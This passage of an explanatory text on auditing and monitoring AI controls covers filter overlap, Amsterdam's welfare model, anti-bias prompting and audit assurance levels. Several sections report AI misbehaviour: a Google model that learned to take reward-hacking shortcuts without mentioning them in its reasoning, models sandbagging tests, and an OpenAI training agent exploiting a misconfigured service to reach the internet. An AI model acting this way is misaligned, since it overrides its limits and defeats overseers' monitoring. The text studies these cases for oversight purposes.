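Live figures are harder to interpret because the users change as well. The hiring screen's impact ratio was low only because the company pooled its warehouse and office jobs. If the company stopped hiring for the office job in the month it retrained the screen, the pooled ratio would rise from 0.76 to 1.00 even if the retraining had no effect. Comparing the results with those from branches that kept the old screen helps. If the gap falls from 10 points to 4 in branches with the new screen and from 9 to 6 in the others, the best estimate of the retraining's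 effect is a reduction of 6 − 3 = 3 points.

A randomised trial is better still. The company could randomly assign each applicant to the old or new screen, so that the two groups differ only by chance. For the assistant, the developer should randomise by user rather than by request, because a user whose request is blocked could otherwise try again and get the other version.

Some trials would be unethical, such as one that gives half the public an assistant with no protection against requests for poison recipes. The developer can instead leave the existing filter on for everyone and run the new one in shadow mode, where it classifies the same answers and records its decisions without acting on them. The records show what the new filter would block, but not how people would react, for example whether they would keep rephrasing until something got through.

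### How much risk two controls leave

Suppose that 1,000 of the assistant's million monthly requests are harmful. The model itself declines 90% of them, and the filter's developer says that it catches 95% of harmful answers. The number that reaches users is

harmful requests × share the model answers × share of those answers the filter misses

If the filter's misses are independent of the model's, 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5 answers reach users a month. But the 100 requests that got past the model are unlikely to be typical. Many will be disguised, say as a chemistry lesson or a scene in a novel, and a disguise that gets past the model may well get past the filter too, especially if the developer trained both on similar examples. If the filter catches only half of these answers, 50 reach users a month instead of 5.

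Both results are consistent with the advertised 95% catch rate. If the model answered all 1,000 requests, the filter would miss 50 of the answers. In the worst case, all 50 are answers to the 100 requests that the model still answers. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the model's failures and the filter's would raise the number of missed answers from 5 to about 12.

The table gives the number of harmful answers that reach users each month with each control on or off:

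| | Filter off | Filter on, independent misses | Filter on, complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Model that declines 90% | 100 | 5 | 50 |

With complete overlap, the filter alone leaves 50 harmful answers, and adding the refusal training still leaves 50. A company that tested each control separately would find that one stops 90% and the other 95%, but it wouldn't know which column described its system. It needs to test the controls together, or at least test the filter on answers that got past the model. This takes many requests. If 100 of 1,000 harmful requests get past the model and the filter catches 50 of those, the 95% interval for its catch rate is about 40% to 60%. With 200 requests, only about 20 would get past the model, and the interval would be roughly 30% to 70%.

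The 50 remaining answers may also be more dangerous than average, because someone who disguises a request is probably more determined. Counting answers would then understate the residual risk.

The filter may also block legitimate requests. If it wrongly blocks 0.5% of the 999,000 legitimate requests each month, it blocks about 5,000. That is about 53 for each harmful answer it stops if the misses are independent, and 100 if it catches only half of the harmful answers. In the second case, a company that assumed independence would think the filter stopped almost twice as many harmful answers as it did.

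### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam worked harder than most cities to remove a bias from a model, but the correction still failed in live use. The city wanted the model, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications that might contain errors, and hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. In 2025, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation based on the city's code and documents, and on tests the city ran for the journalists. Rotterdam, by contrast, had told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

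A flag from Smart Check did not reject an application, but investigators could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city therefore decided to equalise the share of each group that the model flagged wrongly:

people wrongly flagged / everyone in the group

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

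To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted when the model learned. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more. Among those that hadn't, it did the reverse. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. According to the pilot's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

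From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In most comparisons, the bias had reversed since the first test. Investigations mostly increased, and the chance of finding an application that needed one barely changed. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

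The training data probably explains part of the failure. More than half of its cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients, so Lighthouse thinks the cut-off was too low for real applicants. The city's fairness measure also depends on the share of people who need investigation. In one set of results for the original model, 53% of Dutch applicants had not needed investigation. The model flagged 25.86% of those people, or 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. If 90% had not needed investigation, the same error rate would have meant wrongly flagging 23% of all Dutch applicants.

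This explains why the model flagged too many people, but Lighthouse found it harder to explain why the disadvantaged groups changed places. Chance may have played a part, since a three-month pilot gives limited data on each group. The city also couldn't compare the model with its caseworkers during the pilot, because the model had replaced them completely. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would at least have shown whether the model was doing worse than they were.

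The city had corrected only for nationality, and this affected other groups before the pilot started. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be flagged when they had done nothing wrong, and the reweighting widened that gap. It also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people in the share of flags that were wrong. Such conflicts between fairness measures are hard to avoid when base rates differ. Small differences in these results deserve some caution because the journalists saw only totals and the city could not exactly reproduce its earlier analysis.

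### Anti-bias instructions in realistic prompts

Companies that use language models can add an instruction to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, which is cheaper than retraining. Earlier studies had found that this nearly eliminated racial and gender bias in simple tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether it still worked with prompts more like those a real employer would write.

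Researchers adapted two existing tests, one of which used 111 real CVs from information technology. Models decided whether to interview candidates who differed only in signs of race or gender, such as their names. The models showed little bias when given any of four anti-bias instructions. The researchers then kept the instructions the same but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta's page, Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

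When the researchers asked these three models to reason before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this test, they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Someone who stopped testing after adding the reasoning step would have concluded that it had solved the problem.

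Whenever the added details produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The bias was about as large after the researchers removed an obvious possible cause, the text about diversity from Meta's careers page. Reading the models' explanations didn't help identify the cause either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

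Karvonen and Marks then tried a control that works inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and used the difference to find a direction *u* that tracks race. They set a neutral value *b* halfway between the two groups' average positions along that direction. For each activation *v*, they replaced *v* with

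*v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) × *u*

For example, if the average position along that direction is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, every activation moves to 2 along it and keeps its other information. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer of the model.

In the four openly available models the researchers tested, the remaining bias was typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The control also worked when the only hint of race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. This evidence is fairly strong because the researchers compared the same models with the control on and off, and tuned the control by finding the directions in a different set of texts from the CVs they tested it on.

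The researchers also checked the mitigation for side effects. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two of the models, but by 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, the share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

The study compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, so the edit could have changed how the models treat older or disabled applicants without anyone noticing. Most of the prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real ones would include. The method also needs access to a model's activations, which a company doesn't have if it uses the model through an API. All the models tested are now old, and newer ones may respond differently to the same instructions. A company that relies on such an instruction should still test it in the exact prompt it plans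 to use, and again whenever someone edits that prompt.

### When the metric improves and the risk does not

Most metrics count only the problems that someone can detect:

measured problems = actual problems × share detected

A control can lower the measured result by preventing problems or by making them harder to detect. If developers train a system to lower that result, they reward both, and the system may learn whichever is easier.

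*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which this happened. Google was penalising a model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good grade in training without properly doing the task. By mistake, it also applied the penalty to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The run was small and did not contribute to any product.

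*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. A team that monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

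In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty was therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run, although two runs of a small model don't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

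Such penalties are tempting because they can work at first. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training reward can produce more capable and better-behaved agents, as long as the training pressure is low. Accidentally grading a model's reasoning doesn't always do visible damage either. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's evidence that such grading had not made the model harder to monitor. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

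Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents can make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest mistake, because the model's reasoning no longer reveals its intention. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report relied little on reading the reasoning, which limits the harm to that report's conclusions.

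The best protection is a second measure that isn't used in training. Google could detect the problem because it looked at the solutions as well as the reasoning. If the assistant's developer trains it against one grader, people could check a random sample of the answers that grader marks as safe. If the grader's count of harmful answers falls but the count from the human checks stays the same, the model has probably learned to pass the grader's checks without producing fewer harmful answers.

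### Fairness by making everyone worse off

A control can also close a real gap, as measured by a sound metric, and still do harm. Suppose a cancer test finds 90% of tumours in group A and 80% in group B. The developer adjusts it to treat the groups equally, and it now finds 75% in both. For every 1,000 patients with cancer in each group, the test now misses 150 more tumours in group A and 50 more in group B, an outcome philosophers call levelling down.

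*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that research on fair algorithms has this problem because it adopted strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters, without really defending it. Common fairness metrics measure the gap between groups but not how well each group does. The hiring company's specification has the same flaw, since a screen that passed 60% of qualified people from both groups would score better than one that passed 85% from one group and 81% from the other.

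The objection is weaker when people compete for a fixed number of places. When the test misses a tumour in one patient, no other patient benefits. But if recruiters can see only 500 applicants, each person the screen rejects from group A frees a place that could go to someone from group B. Lowering group A's rate then benefits group B, so it isn't levelling down.

An egalitarian can also reply that equality is one value among several. On this view, the adjusted cancer test is worse overall but better in one respect, because neither group gets worse care than the other. Critics answer that it can't be better in any respect if it is better for nobody. The philosopher Campbell Brown has challenged them to explain what they mean by "better in a respect", since their objection depends on it. The dispute bears on whether equality is valuable in itself, but neither side has to recommend the adjusted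 test.

A more practical defence is that requiring equal results gives the developer a reason to improve a product that works well for group A and badly for group B. If the regulator lets the developer sell it as it is, the developer may never fix it. Under the requirement, group A's loss may be temporary. That is a reasonable risk for a convenience, such as paying by face recognition, when the developer could close the gap by collecting more data, but not for cancer tests, because people may die before the test improves.

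Requiring that no group's rate fall below its level before the change would rule out levelling down, but it is probably too strict. A version of the test that found 88% of tumours in both groups would break this rule, even though, per 1,000 patients with cancer in each group, it would find 80 more tumours in group B and miss 20 more in group A. It makes more sense to publish each group's rate before and after the change, along with the gap between groups, and to make the developer justify any group's loss by what another group gains.

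## How an audit tests whether a control works

A before-and-after test shows what a control did to a set of test cases, but not whether staff kept the control running for the rest of the year, which an auditor also has to find out. The auditor checks two properties separately, because staff may ignore a sound control or follow a useless one. Design effectiveness means that the control would reduce the risk enough if people carried it out as intended. Operating effectiveness means that people did carry it out as intended throughout a period.

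Most of the method comes from financial auditing, where auditors test the controls that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. The main US standard is *AS 2201*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Most of the standard's steps also work for AI controls.

### From the scope to the report

Suppose the hiring company makes permanent its rule that recruiters must read every application the screen rejects, and now also requires them to record each review before the rejection email goes out. The screen rejects 810 of the 1,500 applicants, including 130 who are qualified, and the review is meant to find those 130.

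The auditor first settles the scope (which version of the screen, which offices and which months the audit covers) and the criteria for passing. The company might claim that recruiters skip no more than 5% of the reviews and find at least 80% of the wrongful rejections. An auditor can check that claim, unlike a claim that recruiters "exercise meaningful oversight".

Next, the auditor traces each risk to the controls that are supposed to reduce it. The PCAOB recommends working down from the overall risks to individual controls, and suggests asking "what could go wrong?" For example, a qualified applicant could lose out because the screen scores her too low, the software garbles her CV, or her application never reaches the review queue. A recruiter who reads the original CV can spot a low score or a garbled file. A recruiter who reads only the software's summary will probably miss the garbled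 file, and neither can help if the application never reaches the queue. Auditors can skip controls whose failure couldn't cause serious harm, which leaves more time for the others.

It makes sense to test a control's design before looking at many cases, because some controls would fail even if people carried them out perfectly. If recruiters reviewed a random 10% of rejections, even perfect reviewers would find only about 13 of the 130 mistakes. In *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013), the Center for Audit Quality, a US body with accounting firms as members, summarises official guidance on controls that consist of a manager's review. Under this guidance, auditors should consider how detailed the reviewed figures are, what triggers an investigation, how often the review happens, and whether the reviewers have enough competence, authority and information. If a manager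 reviewed only the screen's overall selection rates once a month, the figures would not be detailed enough. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in individual pymetrics positions that pooled figures hid, and reading the pooled figures more carefully would not have revealed it.

The auditor then confirms that the control exists, often by following one application from arrival to rejection email and watching where the review happens. This exposes procedures that exist only in a manual, but it shows only that the control worked once.

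Testing whether a control operated throughout a period requires evidence from the whole period. Suppose the assistant's filter ran from January to June except for nine days in March, because an engineer turned it off to fix a fault and forgot to turn it back on. If the assistant produced 200 harmful answers a month and the filter missed 5% of them when it was on, about 60 reached users in the nine days without the filter, compared with 57 in the other 172 days. An auditor who checked 25 of the 181 days at random would have about a one-in-four chance of missing all nine, but could check every day if the log was complete.

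Auditors also can't assume the filter was on just because nobody complained. According to CAQ, US auditors must test a control directly and may not infer that it works just because they found no errors in the accounts. If they test it partway through the year, they must also update the results to the date their report covers.

Once the tests are done, the auditor rates each failure by the harm it could have allowed, whether or not any harm occurred. The PCAOB calls the most serious failures material weaknesses. A single one means the company's controls over its accounts aren't effective, even if the accounts contain no material error. By the same reasoning, nine days without a filter would be a serious failure even if nobody had asked for anything dangerous. Small failures can also add up. If 40 engineers can turn the filter off without approval, this does no direct harm, but it makes all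 the auditor's conclusions about the filter less certain.

The final report should state what the auditor tested, for which version and period, against which criteria, and what they left out. Owotogbe and colleagues explain that a test produces observations, while an auditor must also judge whether the evidence adequately supports the claim and state the limits of that judgement.

### Four kinds of evidence

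Auditors usually rank the evidence about a control from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | Example for the filter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask engineers whether the filter checks every answer | They may be mistaken, or have a reason to say yes |
| Observation | Watch the filter block a harmful answer | It covers one moment, and people take more care when someone is watching |
| Inspection | Read the filter's logs and the records of changes to it | Records can be incomplete or false |
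| Reperformance (repeating the control oneself) | Run past answers through the filter again and compare the results with the logged decisions | It covers only the repeated cases |

The ranking is a rule of thumb. Reperformance is the best way to find out whether the filter can recognise harmful answers, but an auditor needs the logs to check whether it was on in March. Testing both design and operation therefore requires both kinds of evidence.

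When a control is a review done by people, CAQ warns that asking managers about it is not sufficient, and that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. Auditors should look at what the reviewers investigated and what they concluded. For the recruiters, that means finding out which rejections they overturned and why.

The auditor also needs to test the records. The screen rejected 810 people, so the list the auditor samples from should have 810 entries. If it has only 770, the missing 40 may well be the cases that skipped the review, and no sample from the list can include them. Comparing the number of entries with the number of rejection emails would reveal the problem.

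Software is easier to audit than people in one respect, because the filter should work about as well in June as it did in January if nobody has changed it or its settings. The auditor can therefore test one version thoroughly and then inspect the records of changes. A recruiter may become rushed over the same months, so the auditor has to sample reviews from the whole period.

### A review that finds a third of the errors

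Suppose the auditor draws a random sample of 60 rejections, looks for a recorded review of each, and finds that three have none. The failure rate in the sample is 5%, but the rate across all 810 rejections could be higher. Its 95% upper limit is about 12%, or roughly 100 rejections. The sample therefore doesn't support the company's claim that recruiters skip no more than 5% of the reviews. Even with no failures, a sample of 60 would only just have supported it.

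A recruiter may have done a review and forgotten to record it. The auditor can check whether the system shows that someone opened the file, but shouldn't rely on the recruiter's word alone.

For the other 57 rejections, the record may show only that someone clicked a button. To test the reviews, the auditor plants known errors. The auditor takes 40 old applications that two recruiters independently judged to be clearly qualified, changes the names, marks them as rejected and mixes them into the queue. The reviewers, who know that such tests happen but not when, review all 40, restore 14 and confirm the rejection of the other 26.

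A catch rate of 14 / 40 = 35% has a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 50%, far below the 80% that the company claimed. If the planted errors are typical and recruiters review 95% of rejections, the control corrects

0.95 × 0.35 ≈ 33%

of wrongful rejections. About 43 of the 130 qualified people get through after all, and 87 don't. If the recruiters reviewed every rejection, they would rescue only two or three more. If they caught twice as many errors, they would rescue another 43. But an auditor who only inspected records would have found the missing reviews and nothing else, and the company could have fixed those and announced that a person checks every rejection.

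The auditor also has to compare the catch rate with how often the reviewers restore people they shouldn't. Reviewers who restored 35% of applications at random would also catch about 14 of the 40 errors. The auditor should therefore mix in applications from clearly unqualified people. If the reviewers restored only 5% of those, they would be showing some judgement, but would still let through about 34 of the 680 unqualified people the screen had correctly rejected.

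An auditor can't tell from a low catch rate alone whether the control's design or its operation is at fault. Suppose the procedure allows ten minutes per application, but according to the logs a typical review takes 40 seconds. The recruiters are not following the procedure. To test the design, the auditor could have some of them follow it in full on a fresh set of 40 errors. If they caught 34, the company would need to give its recruiters more time or fewer cases. If they caught only 15, the procedure would be inadequate, perhaps because it shows recruiters the screen's low score before they read the CV.

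Breaking the result down by group is also useful. Suppose the reviewers caught 10 of the 20 planted errors from group A but only 4 of the 20 from group B. These samples are too small to prove anything, but if the rates held, the review would raise the true positive rate from 80% to 89.5% for group A and to only 83.8% for group B. The screen had no gap between the groups, so the review would have created one of nearly six percentage points, which is above the company's own limit.

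Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and reviewers who know about the tests may be more careful than usual. A good check is to have two other recruiters re-examine some of the real rejections that the reviewers confirmed.

### When professionals oversee a discriminatory system

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, partly to protect fundamental rights. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on whether oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

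The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants did as many sums as they could in five minutes and, in a separate game, decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" models did not. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

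In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 had no AI, 474 had recommendations from a fair model and 477 had them from a generic model. Those with AI could see how the model graded each characteristic, and the researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

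The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices whichever model they had.

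Even when the model graded one applicant two grades higher than the other, the reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they were not just obeying the software. An auditor who counted how often they disagreed with the model would have correctly concluded that they exercised plenty of independent judgement, but that judgement didn't cancel out the discrimination. Overrides are therefore poor evidence that a review works. The auditor has to compare the final, post-review decisions across groups.

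The professionals in the experiment chose between two people instead of checking a decision someone had already made, as the recruiters did, so the results don't give a catch rate to compare with the 14 out of 40. Most of the professionals would also have earned more by always following the model, whether fair or generic, so they had a financial reason to overlook the discrimination. But real recruiters often have similar incentives. In interviews with 13 participants, Gaudeul and colleagues found that people put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

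Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software and complained that they never learned how their decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Planted errors would supply some of that data, since the company can show reviewers which ones they missed.

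### What the auditor gets to see

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the company lets them examine. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three types of access. Black-box access allows only queries, white-box access includes the model's internals, and "outside-the-box" access covers material about how people built and used the system.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What they can conclude |
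|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs and read the outputs | How often this version fails on inputs like the tested ones |
| Model internals | Inspect the model's weights (its learned numbers) and the activations they produce | Whether there are signs of behaviour that the queries didn't reveal |
| Documents and logs | Read code, data, internal test results and records of decisions | Whether staff appear to have carried out the controls during the period |

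An auditor can prove that a filter fails with a single query that gets a harmful answer. Queries are much weaker evidence that the filter works, partly because the auditor may be testing a different model from the one the public uses. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest building statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to check that the two match. They also point out that an auditor needs a version without safeguards to find out how much harm could result if the safeguards failed.

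Access to a model's internals can help an auditor investigate sandbagging, which means that a model deliberately does worse in a test than it could. But even a complete understanding of the internals would not show whether the company had followed its own rule about testing before release. To check the recruiters' review, the auditor needs access to the logs, the procedure and the recruiters much more than access to the model.

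Companies have good reasons to limit auditors' access, since a leak could expose trade secrets or the model itself. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on company premises or in secure computing environments. These arrangements should also stop the company from watching the tests and tuning the system to pass them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested a secure environment with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that weren't in production.

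### Certificates, test reports and assurance opinions

When a company says an outsider has "audited" its AI, it may mean that an auditor has certified its policies, roles and procedures under ISO/IEC 42001. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that carry out these audits, including the competence of their auditors. That should make certificates more reliable, but they still cover only how the company manages its AI. A certified hiring company has a process for finding and correcting weak controls, but its recruiters could still be missing two-thirds of the errors when it is certified.

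The company could also mean that an outside laboratory has tested its model. Such a test gives direct evidence of how one version behaved on one set of cases, but usually none about what staff did with the model afterwards.

In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner gives a formal conclusion on a stated claim, such as that the recruiters reviewed at least 95% of rejections between January and June. ISAE 3000, the general international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements, allows two levels. For reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty, the practitioner does enough work to state that the claim is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work and state only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the claim is wrong. The two can sound alike to a customer, but a practitioner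 who interviewed the head of recruitment and read the procedure might find nothing wrong with the review, even though the planted errors would show that it mostly doesn't work. US auditors have to obtain reasonable assurance about a listed company's controls over its accounts.

Internal auditors, who work for the company but not for the team they check, can do much of the same testing. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), offers an AI Auditing Framework. It covers the governance, management and auditing of AI, according to the IIA's *Artificial intelligence in internal auditing*. The framework is guidance on what to examine, so using it doesn't give a company a certificate or an opinion to show its customers. Internal auditors are well placed to run planted-error tests because they can return every month and already know where the records are. But outsiders will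 reasonably trust their conclusions less.

### Who pays the auditor

The PCAOB requires auditors to be independent and limits how far they can rely on work by the company's own staff. Auditors should not use the work of people with little objectivity, even if they are highly competent. They should do more of the testing themselves when a control is riskier. At the hiring company, the auditor could use figures from an internal audit team after checking them, but not figures from the manager who bought the screen.

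NIST similarly advises organisations to check whether the people who test and oversee their AI systems have enough independence, standing and resources. It also advises checking whether the testing process gives people an incentive to find risks, which testers would lack if their bonuses depended on releasing the system on time.

Outside auditors have a conflict of interest because the company they examine usually chooses and pays them. An auditor who reports that a control has failed may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Auditors also have a reason to be strict, since their opinions have little value without a reputation for honesty. But leniency damages that reputation only if someone discovers the bad audits, and outsiders rarely can when the evidence is confidential.

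Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to clients and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors, as the PCAOB does for accounting firms, and could revoke their accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. It requires payment by someone other than the audited company only at its higher levels of assurance.

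### Graded assurance for frontier developers

These levels are for developers of frontier AI, which the paper defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | Typical length | What an auditor can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
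| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between the documents and what staff do; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
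| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can judge whether a control looks sensible and passes some basic tests, but they can hardly tell whether staff operated it all year. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other professions would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read its release checklists and decision records, and interview staff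 about how they really make decisions. Auditors need this evidence to conclude that the company followed its release rule for a particular model.

Nobody can yet carry out audits at the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4. In January 2026, the paper estimated that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. AAL-4 would need unannounced inspections and hardware that can prove what computations it has run. This level borrows from arms-control verification because governments might one day want to check each other's AI developers.

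The paper describes its cost figures as loose guesses, and there is little experience so far to show whether an AAL-2 audit finds the problems it is supposed to find. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might get more work if developers adopted the scheme. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but the paper recommends that auditors disclose this kind of interest.

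Illinois has passed a bill that requires an annual third-party audit of AI developers' security safeguards, CPO Magazine reports. The effect of such a law will depend on how thorough the audits have to be. An auditor could meet a vague requirement by reading the company's policies and interviewing a few managers.

### A control that an auditor could test

Developers can make an auditor's work much easier by stating their controls precisely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains and monitors its models. One control is a central system for stopping jobs that run a model on the company's research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job, and that output also stops if the system goes down.

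Like the robustness claim for the output filter, this claim specifies the system, the behaviour and the limit. It also specifies when timing starts. An auditor could pick running jobs at random, order a halt without warning the researchers, and time how long the model keeps producing output. If all 59 halts tested took less than 35 seconds each, the auditor could be 95% confident that at least 95% of halts do. The auditor could also shut down the central system in a controlled trial and see whether the output stops. OpenAI states that the system connects every research job that runs a model. The auditor should check this by comparing the system's list of jobs with an independent record of what the computers are running, because a job missing from the list might not stop.

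The claim doesn't cover the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since set up its research systems to stop a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. To test that control, an auditor would have to measure the time from when the model first reaches the internet, for example by creating a harmless imitation of the September connection and timing how long it lasts.

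## Monitoring a system in use

An auditor who reports in July on the first half of the year can't tell the hiring company how its screen will behave in August. By then the company may be hiring for different jobs, and the supplier may have changed the model. Monitoring is supposed to reveal such changes early enough for someone to act.

### What to watch

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the material into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service stays up), human factors (how people and the system affect each other), security, compliance, and large-scale impacts.

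The report mostly lists unsolved problems. Participants had no agreed standards for what to measure, how to set a baseline, or how far a result may move before someone has to review it. They also complained about costs and a shortage of qualified staff. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report doesn't test any monitoring methods, so it is better evidence of what practitioners find hard than of what works.

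The hiring screen's inputs and outputs are the easiest to monitor. The company knows at once how many people applied for each job, how many files the software couldn't read, and what share of each group passed. These figures don't show whether the decisions were right. A new employee's first performance review may be six months away, and the company never gets one for a person it rejected. The best substitute is probably the blind review by recruiters in the company's original specification. The recruiters would have to repeat it regularly with new applications.

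Random samples are much less useful for the assistant. If ten of the million answers that reach users each month are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. Reviewers will find more harmful answers by reading those that the filter almost blocked and those that users reported, although the share of harmful answers in these groups is a poor estimate of the overall share. Privacy also limits monitoring, because logs detailed enough to explain a failure can identify users.

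Overrides by staff are easy to count but hard to interpret. Suppose recruiters restored 8% of rejected applications in January and 3% in June. The screen may have improved, or the recruiters may have stopped reading carefully. Planted errors, which the auditor used to test the review, can help show which happened. If recruiters still catch as many of them as in January, the screen has probably improved.

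Complaints reveal failures nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor measure of how common a failure is. If the screen wrongly rejects 50 people from group A and 100 from group B, the company could still get five complaints from each group. This would happen if 10% of those wrongly rejected from group A complained, but only 5% of those from group B. Many rejected applicants won't know that software was involved. Participants in the NIST workshops also warned that people mostly ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

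Public incident databases are also a poor guide to how often AI systems fail. The OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT each run one, but Rao and colleagues note that such databases use different criteria. There is no central body to report to, companies have little incentive to report, and participants thought that incident monitoring depended heavily on news coverage. A rise in recorded incidents could therefore mean more failures, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. The databases are still useful for finding failures to test for. To estimate a rate, a company needs its own log of incidents and near misses, and a count of how often people used the system.

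### When the inputs drift

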